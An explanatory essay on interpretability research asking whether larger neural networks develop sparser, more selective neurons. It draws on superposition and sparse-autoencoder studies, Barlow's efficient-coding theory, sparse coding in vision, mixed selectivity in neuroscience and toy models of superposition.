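# Do Larger Neural Networks Develop Sparser, More Selective Features?

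## What sparse and selective mean, and what changes when a network grows

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, called neurons, with adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strengths of those connections until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, often look at which inputs make a single neuron respond. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one recognizable thing, while polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

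Growth affects how specific a network's neurons are in two opposing ways. A larger network has more neurons, so it can devote more of them to a single thing each. But it also learns more distinctions, and each needs a place in the network. A small language model might get by with a rough category of "computer code", while a large one separates JavaScript from TypeScript and working code from buggy code. If the number of neurons grows faster than the number of things worth representing, the typical neuron should become more specific. If both grow at the same rate, neurons can stay just as mixed, even in a network a hundred times the size. Nobody can settle this by counting, because there is no complete list of what any large network represents.

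### The parts that grow

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token separately and contain the neurons. A layer's width, written m, is the number of dimensions in its representation. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as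 the stream has dimensions.

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through an activation function. The output is the neuron's activation. A simple activation function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many recent models activations can also be negative, so some researchers study the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and call each side a pole.

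In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which can make features more likely to align with single neurons. The dimensions of the residual stream aren't neurons, because no activation function acts on them individually. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so it makes little sense to ask what a single dimension responds to.

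Developers make networks larger by widening the layers and adding more of them, and they often train on more data as well. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) covers language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Over that 300-fold range, the neuron count grew only 50-fold, from about 40 thousand to 2 million. Most of the gap is due to width, because each neuron in a wider model reads from and writes to a wider stream and so has more connections. An extra layer adds neurons without widening anything. This difference matters for any theory about how crowded a layer is, because crowding depends on m and not on the total number of neurons in the model.

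### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is JavaScript". This definition is loose, but nobody has a much better one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and wrote with this one in mind: a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem for a question about size, because the definition assumes that a large enough network gives every feature its own neuron, which is one of the claims in dispute.

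Networks seem to represent most features as directions. A feature's direction is the pattern across many neurons or dimensions that represents it, and when several features are present, their patterns add up, each in proportion to its strength. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the direction for JavaScript is (1, 0), and the direction for Korean text is (0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron is used for both features. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the results. On a JavaScript file with no Korean in it, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading for Korean is 0.6 when it should be 0, an error called interference.

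Features don't interfere when their directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which leaves some features with only a fraction of a dimension to themselves (their feature capacity). This overlap can cause little interference. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, and if features are rare, two that overlap will seldom be present together.

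When a feature lies across many neurons, a common tool for finding its direction is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a small transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Given the layer's activations x, the autoencoder uses a weighted sum and a ReLU to compute a strength fᵢ for every entry in the dictionary. It then rebuilds x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the squared error of the rebuilt activations and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. The team tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. Because the researcher chooses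 the dictionary's size, it doesn't measure how many features the network has. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which is one reason researchers are again interested in how individual neurons behave.

### Sparsity and selectivity

Activation sparsity can be described using a table with a row for every input, a column for every neuron, and a mark wherever that neuron is active on that input. The fewer cells are marked, the sparser the activations. The fraction of marked cells in a row is the share of neurons active on that input, and the fraction in a column is the share of inputs that activate that neuron. The average across rows equals the average across columns because both count the same marks, but very different networks can have the same average.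 If 1% of the cells are marked, every neuron might be active on 1% of inputs, or 1% of the neurons might be active on every input and the rest on none.

Measuring sparsity also requires a rule for what counts as active, because many recent activation functions rarely give an exact zero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) based their rule on how activations affect the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of MLP neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those few blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons models of different sizes need on each token. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3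 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Whether larger models are sparser therefore depends on whether sparsity is measured by the share of neurons or the number.

Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to one feature and nothing else, and it is distinct from sparsity. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like that would still be polysemantic even if it were so sparse that it fired on only one token in a thousand. A neuron that fires on all English text and on nothing else is perfectly selective, but it is almost always active on a mostly English corpus.

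Selectivity is harder to define than sparsity because it depends on what counts as one thing, as Tigges and colleagues note. A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this with a hypothetical researcher who never learned much thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks entropy. It goes up when the system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher dismisses it as polysemantic.

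Whether a neuron looks selective also depends on whether a study examines its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look unselective, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". A study of inputs and a study of outputs could therefore disagree about this neuron without either being mistaken.

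### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it, though people often treat the two as the same thing. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse, in a glossary entry quoted in the Alignment Forum copy of the LessWrong essay.

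If every neuron carried only one feature, m neurons could carry at most m features, so a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that carry more than one. These mixed neurons can be a minority, since a layer of 1,000 neurons could use 900 for one feature each and the other 100 to carry thousands more.

Superposition can occur in parts of a model that have no neurons, such as the residual stream, even if every neuron in the model responds to only one feature. An MLP layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions writes to the stream along four times as many vectors as can be mutually perpendicular there. If each neuron represented a different feature, those features would have to overlap in the stream.

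Mixed neurons without superposition are easy to construct. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent just two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The features don't interfere with each other, yet both neurons respond to both features. The LessWrong essay gives a less artificial example, a small network that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural way to do this with ReLU neurons is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first, which gives xy. Some of the neurons fire when x is large or when y is large. They look polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough room to represent both separately.

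Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks with clean neurons by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition and makes activation on a single input about as sparse as it can be, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right whenever A appears and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the mixed neuron. This argument depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models use. With squared error, mixed and clean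 neurons can have the same loss.

### Excess kurtosis

Nobody can read example texts for two million neurons, so researchers look for statistics that can stand in for selectivity. One is excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and most are near the average. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3 so that a bell curve scores zero.

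An on-off neuron whose activation is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean activation of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average fourth power of its deviation from the mean is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0657. Dividing by 0.09² gives 8.1, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of about 5. For an on-off neuron that is active on a fraction p of inputs, the excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is about 95 when p is 1%.

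The formula depends only on p, so for such a neuron excess kurtosis measures how rarely it fires. A neuron that fires only on JavaScript, at 1% of inputs, scores 95, and so does a neuron that fires at 1% of inputs, half of them JavaScript and half Korean. A perfectly selective neuron for a feature present in half of all inputs scores −2. A neuron that mixes two unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of inputs, scores about 495, five times as high as the JavaScript-only neuron. This is a problem for comparisons across network sizes, because if larger networks pick up rarer features, the excess kurtosis of their activations can rise even when the neurons are exactly as mixed as before. Real activations vary in strength, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't remove the problem.

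Dravid and colleagues use the statistic differently. They compare the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary, then compute the excess kurtosis of those similarity scores. A high value means that the neuron acts strongly on a small set of tokens. The value doesn't depend on how often the neuron fires, so it is closer to a measure of selectivity. But it can't distinguish a neuron that acts on the names of ten fruits from one that acts on the names of five fruits and five airports. The researchers offer it only as proxy evidence, because monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition.

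### Four quantities and four views

A claim that larger networks have more selective neurons could be about the number of selective neurons, their share of all neurons, how selective they are, or, more loosely, how much feature directions overlap. These don't have to change together. The figures below are invented but possible.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
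| Selective neurons | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Their share | 10% | 2% |
| Their average selectivity (0 to 1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average selectivity of the other neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average overlap between feature directions | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The large network has twenty times as many selective neurons, and they are more selective than those in the small network. But they make up only a fifth as large a share of all neurons, so a neuron picked at random is less selective on average. The average falls from 0.15 to about 0.12, even though neither the selective neurons nor the rest became less selective. The overlap could have dropped just because the layers are wider, without any neuron becoming more selective.

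Four views predict different combinations. The efficient-coding view, which comes from the study of vision and the statistics of natural images, predicts that each neuron becomes more specialized as the number of neurons grows. A rival view is that networks stay in superposition at every size, because they always have more features to represent than dimensions, and that greater width reduces interference. Dravid and colleagues report that as networks grow, the neurons that recur across independently trained models become more numerous and more selective, but make up a smaller share of a population that otherwise stays mixed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are legible at every size but are coarser in small networks, which might have a single car neuron where a larger network has neurons for many specific kinds of car.

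## The efficient-coding case that more neurons make each neuron more selective

Efficient coding is the neuroscience theory that nervous systems represent the world as fully as they can with the resources they use. If activity is one of those resources, there is a good case that adding neurons should make each one more selective. The case requires both that extra neurons let a population represent the same things with less activity and that this lower activity makes each neuron respond to fewer kinds of things. A 1961 argument about nerve impulses supports the first claim, and much of the support for the second comes from computer models of vision in the 1990s.

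### Barlow's economy of impulses

Much of the theory goes back to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), which proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. In Barlow's simplified model, a nerve fiber either carries an impulse in a short interval or doesn't. The relay uses the code that needs the fewest impulses on average, so common inputs produce few impulses and rare inputs produce many.

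In Barlow's smallest example, two fibers, A and B, enter a relay, and two others, X and Y, leave it. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither A nor B fires 900 times, A fires alone 60 times, both fire 35 times, and B fires alone 5 times (these counts are invented). Copying the input takes 135 impulses. The relay can use fewer by staying silent when neither fires and using X for A alone, Y for both, and X and Y together for B alone. This takes 105 impulses and loses no information. But X now fires whenever exactly one of A and B fires, so it can't be described properly in terms of either fiber alone. An efficient neuron may therefore be specific but hard to describe, and Barlow predicted that units in an economical code would often stand for rather complex features of the input.

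Barlow also made an argument about size, prompted by the sensory areas of the cortex having vastly more cells than incoming fibers. If F fibers fire independently, each with probability p, they can carry at most F × H(p) bits per interval, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fiber carries the most information, 1 bit, when p is ½. At p = 0.013 it fires about 38 times less often but still carries 0.1 bits. Replacing 100 fibers at p = ½ with 1,000 at p = 0.013 therefore keeps the total at 100 bits and cuts the average number of impulses per interval from 50 to 13.

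Counting patterns gives nearly the same answer. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 neurons are active, so picking out one of them conveys about 96 bits. With 1,000 neurons, 13 active ones are enough to convey about 97 bits. The number of active neurons falls more slowly after that, and 10,000 neurons still need 9 active ones to pass 96 bits. But the share of neurons that are active keeps falling quickly, from 50% to 1.3% to 0.09%.

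Barlow took this idea to its limit, partly for amusement. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which comes to at most 53 bits per second. One impulse every tenth of a second, from any of a million cells, could carry about 200 bits per second. Barlow therefore suggested that, at the highest level, the brain might represent everything a person senses at a given moment with a handful of active neurons, or even one. *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) proposed a milder version, which Barlow called a speculative dogma. In this version, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons, and each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. This is a claim about selectivity as well as activity.

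Forty years after the original proposal, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of it, because brains clearly don't economize on neurons. The two human optic nerves have just over 2 million fibers, while the primary visual cortex (V1) probably has about a billion neurons, a roughly 500-fold expansion. Barlow had hoped that most of the extra cells would be almost silent, but estimates of firing rates rose once researchers recorded from animals that weren't anesthetized, and there was no convincing evidence of a large silent reserve. The biological evidence for the extreme version of the size argument is therefore weak, though Barlow still thought that economizing on *active* neurons was a good principle.

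### When extra neurons save energy

In his 1961 model, Barlow treats the average rate of impulses as a constraint without saying where the constraint comes from. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, based it on metabolism. They compared the energy a neuron uses to recover from an impulse with the energy it uses while inactive, and showed that the codes with the highest capacity are generally not the best ones when energy use is taken into account. The premise that energy use limits neural codes is sound for brains. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) cite estimates that the adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, and that the cortex's gray matter uses a lot of energy, mostly to transmit electrical signals.

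We can calculate the strength of the effect for an on-off neuron. Suppose an inactive neuron uses 1 unit of energy per interval and an active one uses r units. A neuron that fires with probability p conveys H(p) bits and uses (1 − p) + rp units of energy on average. Maximizing bits per unit of energy gives the condition p = (1 − p)ʳ. If an active neuron uses no more energy than an inactive one, the best p is ½. If it uses 10 times as much, the best p is about 16%, and if it uses 100 times as much, about 3%. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) describe the matching result for neurons that signal with a graded number of impulses. For a fixed average count, an exponential distribution conveys the most information, so low counts are common and high ones increasingly rare.

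The condition for p doesn't include the number of neurons, so a population that gets as many bits as possible from each unit of energy has the same share of active neurons whether it contains a thousand neurons or a million. More neurons lead to sparser activity only if the amount of information stays fixed and inactive neurons use little enough energy. In the counting example, 100 neurons with 50 active use 50 + 50r units of energy, while 1,000 neurons with 13 active use 987 + 13r. The larger population uses less energy only when an active neuron uses more than about 25 times as much as an inactive one.

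### From sparse activity to selective neurons

The argument so far doesn't determine what any neuron responds to. A code could assign a random set of 13 neurons to each possible input. Each neuron would be active on about 1.3% of inputs, but those inputs would have nothing in common, so the neuron would be as polysemantic as possible.

What rules out such codes is a demand that each neuron contribute something consistent whenever it is active. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), imposed this by requiring that a weighted sum of learned patterns rebuild each image. Their algorithm minimizes

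E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I(x,y) is the brightness of the image at each pixel, φᵢ is unit i's pattern, and aᵢ is how active that unit is. The first sum is the reconstruction error, which is zero if the patterns add up to exactly the right image. The second is the penalty on activity. The constant σ sets the scale of the activities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried three functions for S, including the absolute value |x| and log(1 + x²), with similar results. Such functions penalize concentrated activity less than spread-out activity. With σ = 1 and S = |x|, activities of (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, while activities of (0.71, 0.71), which have the same sum of squares, have a penalty of 1.41.

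During training, the algorithm first holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimize E for each image, then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower E on average over many images. Olshausen and Field ran it with 192 units on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns had become small edges or stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They closely resembled the stimuli that drive simple cells in V1. Principal components analysis, a standard method that looks for uncorrelated patterns and has no sparseness penalty, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like those stimuli.

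The activities also became sparser, with kurtosis rising from 7 for random patterns to 20 for learned ones, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. To check selectivity, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response to single spots of light and compared the map with the unit's pattern. The two were very similar, and they attributed the main difference to sparsification making units more selective about what they respond to.

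The result depends on the images too. Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image can be described with a few items from a large set of possible descriptors. They separately tested the algorithm on artificial images, each built from a few known components, and it recovered those components. A penalty on activity can bring out this kind of structure only if the data contain it.

### What happens when the dictionary grows

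A set of patterns is overcomplete if it has more members than the input has effective dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which have nearly the same objective, use overcomplete dictionaries for the same reason.

A two-pixel patch shows how adding a unit can make existing ones more selective. Suppose unit 1 has the pattern (1, 0) and unit 2 has the pattern (0, 1). When both pixels are lit, both units have to be active at strength 1, and the penalty (again with S = |x|) is 2. If we add unit 3 with the pattern (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the patch alone at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 and leaves units 1 and 2 inactive. Unit 1 used to respond whenever its pixel was lit, but it is now inactive when both pixels are equally bright, even though its own pattern hasn't changed.

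Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, describe this competition in general terms. When patterns overlap, the system can represent an input in more than one way, and the penalty makes it use only the patterns it needs. A unit's response then depends on which other units could represent the input better, so it is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels. Olshausen and Field suggest that this could explain some weak nonlinearities in the responses of real simple cells.

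*Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) used much larger dictionaries. As the dictionary size approached ten times the number of dimensions, new types of patterns appeared alongside the familiar edge-like ones. The larger dictionaries could represent images just as accurately with less total absolute activity, and a larger share of that activity was in the strongest units. They were only modestly better at removing noise from images.

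This is about the closest thing to a direct test of size in the sparse-coding literature, and it favors the efficient-coding view. Total activity fell as units were added, as Barlow's formula suggests, and the new units didn't just duplicate the old ones. But total activity doesn't measure selectivity. The images also stayed the same, whereas a language model has more to represent as it grows.

### The missing penalty, and noise as a substitute

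In the two-pixel example, only the penalty favors the solution with a single active unit. Without it, the activities (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1.41) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) all rebuild the patch perfectly. Adding units without the penalty makes more sparse solutions possible but doesn't favor them over denser ones that rebuild the patch equally well.

In ordinary network training, developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, but they rarely add one for active neurons. The metabolic argument doesn't apply either, because standard dense matrix multiplication takes about as much computation for a zero as for any other number.

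Noise can replace the activity penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons on 50,000 small color photographs from the standard CIFAR10 dataset. They added random noise to each photograph and trained the network to output the clean version. The loss didn't penalize activity. With more noise, fewer neurons were active on each input, and the drop wasn't explained by neurons that had stopped activating on any input.

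The explanation lies in how the ReLU handles noise. Noise in the image makes the weighted sum entering each neuron jitter. If the sum is well below zero, the neuron outputs zero and blocks the noise. If it is well above zero, all of the jitter gets through. With jitter of standard deviation 1, a neuron whose sum would otherwise be −3 turns on by mistake about once in 740 images, while one at 0 is on half the time. A neuron therefore works best when its sum stays far below zero by default and jumps far above it when its output is needed. Matching a distinctive pattern in the data helps with this, but larger weights don't, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Neurons with similar weights also pick up similar noise, so their errors don't average out, which pushes neurons toward different patterns.

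When the networks were trained on raw pixels instead of another network's summaries of the images, many neurons developed patterns that the researchers judged by eye to resemble those of cells in V1 and the retina. The networks stayed sparse when the researchers gradually removed the noise in the second half of a longer run. In image classifiers, moderate noise cut the share of active neurons from 66% to 45% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

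Training with noise also made small three-layer transformers sparser, a result more relevant to language models. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained these on Wikipedia text with noise added before each MLP layer, then removed the noise. The share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss of performance. The researchers conclude from their noise-free networks that neural networks don't typically become sparse on their own, yet the starting figures show that most neurons in these transformers were already inactive on a typical input. Ordinary training, or at least the architecture, must exert some pressure towards sparsity, even if noise adds a lot more.

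Training with noise doesn't always make a network sparse, and it can reduce accuracy. In AlexNet, an older convolutional vision network, it cut accuracy on new images from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from neurons that never fired. Activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically didn't produce sparse activity. A three-layer network with noise injected deep inside it learned to make its earlier activations so large that the noise hardly mattered, instead of becoming sparse.

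The team repeated the single-layer experiment with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons, and noise made activity sparser each time, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular width. But this doesn't establish the efficient-coding prediction about size, which is that wider layers will be sparser or more selective at the same level of noise.

### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscience also has evidence for the opposite view, that good neurons often respond to a mixture of things. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) examines the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behavior, where single neurons respond to mixtures of task aspects. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could do only one job,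 the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. They conclude that many of these neurons take part in several tasks and behave differently in different contexts.

Mixed neurons let a simple readout compute more functions. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when a picture shows a cat, another has an activation of 1 when a light is red, and the animal should respond when exactly one of these is true. A linear readout multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either neuron alone should trigger a response. The threshold can't be negative, because the animal shouldn't respond when both activations are 0. The sum of the two weights must then exceed the threshold too, so the animal wrongly responds to a cat with a red light.

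A third neuron that fires only when a cat and a red light appear together solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of ½, the readout gets every case right. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for the four combinations of picture and light, the readout can compute 14 from the original two neurons and all 16 with the third. The third neuron has to combine the other two nonlinearly, because if it just added them, the readout could still compute only 14 rules.

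All of this is consistent with sparse coding. The third neuron responds to only one of the four combinations, so it is sparser than either of the original two if the four are equally common. It is mixed with respect to the experimenter's variables, but perfectly selective if "cat with a red light" counts as a feature. A code with one neuron for each combination is as sparse as possible and also makes all 16 rules available.

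Such codes need a lot of neurons, because 20 yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. But dense mixed codes need about as many if the readout has to be able to compute *every* rule, because that takes at least n − 1 neurons for n situations, whatever the neurons respond to. Dense mixed codes have an advantage when neurons are scarce and the animal needs only some of the rules, because they can cover more situations than there are neurons. This suggests that mixing should become less necessary as a population grows, if the number of situations doesn't grow with it.

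Barlow had made a different objection to dense codes in 2001. To learn what predicts a reward, an animal needs to estimate how often various things happen. In a dense code no single neuron is active for one kind of input and only for that kind, so other inputs contaminate any count based on the neurons' activity. Ten on-off neurons are enough to give 1,000 inputs different patterns. But in the simple model that Barlow describes, counting them all reliably and efficiently takes about 1,000 neurons, with little overlap between the ones that represent different inputs. (A more complex model with adjustable connections needs fewer, though still many more than ten.)

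This would favor selective neurons even if activity used no energy, but it's less clear that it applies to artificial networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss, and it doesn't require any single neuron to count one kind of event cleanly. So I expect the pressure to be weaker in artificial networks than in a brain that learns from local counts, though it may not vanish.

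### The prediction about size

How much sparser a larger network should be depends on how much more it has to represent. The table extends the counting example and shows the fewest active neurons that can convey the required information.

| Neurons | Information to represent | Active neurons needed | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 bits | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | the same | 13 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | twice as much | 31 | 3.1% |
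| 1,000 | ten times as much | 397 | 40% |

Activity can become far sparser if the information grows much more slowly than the number of neurons, but not much sparser if the two grow together. In the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so they look more like the bottom row than the second one. That comparison is loose, because nobody has measured how many bits those models represent.

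Efficient coding thus predicts that neurons become more selective as networks grow if three conditions hold. First, activity must be penalized, or noise must have the same effect as a penalty. Second, the number of features worth representing must grow more slowly than the number of neurons. Third, the data must have sparse structure that individual neurons can match, since otherwise a neuron could be active rarely but still respond to unrelated inputs. Average selectivity should then rise because the *typical* neuron becomes more selective, not just a small part of the population. The theory doesn't require feature directions to overlap less, because the patterns in an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular.

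The pressure on neurons to be selective may change with network size. In a network without added noise, one likely source of unwanted variation is interference between the network's own features, which a wider layer can reduce. If this interference is what pushes neurons to specialize, widening the layer could weaken that pressure even as it adds neurons.

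## What toy models of superposition predict when a layer is widened

In a toy model of superposition, researchers can vary the width of a layer and the number of features in the data. They create the features, so they know how many there are and how rare each one is. After training, they can check which features the network represents and how much the directions for those features overlap.

### A narrow layer that has to rebuild its input

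The standard toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list of n invented features, x₁ to xₙ. On each example, a feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so it is present with probability p = 1 − S. The network first squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the list:

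x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ compares h with each feature's direction, much as a later layer would. The constants b shift each result up or down before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The researchers choose Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, which stands for how much a real network would gain from getting that feature right.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it can remove some of the interference. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. When only the first is present, the reading for the second is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct value, zero. The output is wrong only when both features are present, which seldom happens if they are rare. A slightly negative b lets the ReLU remove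 small positive errors too.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

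### Ignored, dedicated or superposed

The network can ignore a feature, give it its own dimension, or superpose it with others. Elhage and colleagues mapped these three outcomes for two features and one dimension and found sharp boundaries between them.

We can work out the boundaries by comparing the losses of three simple solutions. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. A network that drops the second feature and always outputs its average value has a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). Dropping the first feature instead gives p/3 − p²/4. Superposition, which stores the two in opposite directions, gives (1 + I)p²/6 with b = 0, because errors occur only when both features are present. It has the lowest loss when I is between 1/R and R, where R = 2/p − 2.5.

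| How often each feature is present | Second feature ignored if I is below | Second feature gets the dimension to itself if I is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 198 |

Between the two limits, the features share the dimension. At 60%, they never share it, and the dimension represents only the more important feature. At 1%, they share it until one feature is almost 200 times as important as the other.

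Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. In that case, a wider layer represents more features instead of spacing the same features farther apart.

If the number of features is limited, a layer can't keep representing more of them as it widens. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model at various widths on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 present on a typical input. In narrow layers, the features split into a group that the network kept, with directions of substantial length, and a group whose directions had almost vanished, even though all the features were statistically identical. The network always kept more features than the layer had dimensions. The number of kept features per dimension rose with width at first,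 peaked around the width at which the network kept every feature, and then fell.

So widening a layer makes it more crowded at first, then less crowded. The turning point is at a width roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once and n is the total number of features. How crowded a wider layer is therefore depends a lot on how many features each input contains. In this setup, doubling E would raise the turning point by about 74%, while doubling n would raise it by only 13%.

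### Why only a hidden activation function brings in neurons

These results are about directions in the hidden layer, not single neurons. The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, so rotating it doesn't change the output, just as with a transformer's residual stream. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves that product unchanged because (OW)ᵀOW = WᵀW.

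Elhage and colleagues broke this symmetry by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. When features were present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons each represented one feature and the other two shared three features. At 12%, only one neuron was still monosemantic, and at 8% none were.

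A weakness of this version is that copying an input doesn't require a hidden ReLU. Where possible, the network bypasses it, for instance by keeping its neurons in the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect. The researchers therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Giving each feature its own neurons takes two per feature, so the 40 neurons could handle 20 of the 100 features this way. The neurons were all monosemantic when features were present 30% of the time and all highly polysemantic at 0.1%. In between, networks had both kinds, and the monosemantic neurons mostly served the most important features.

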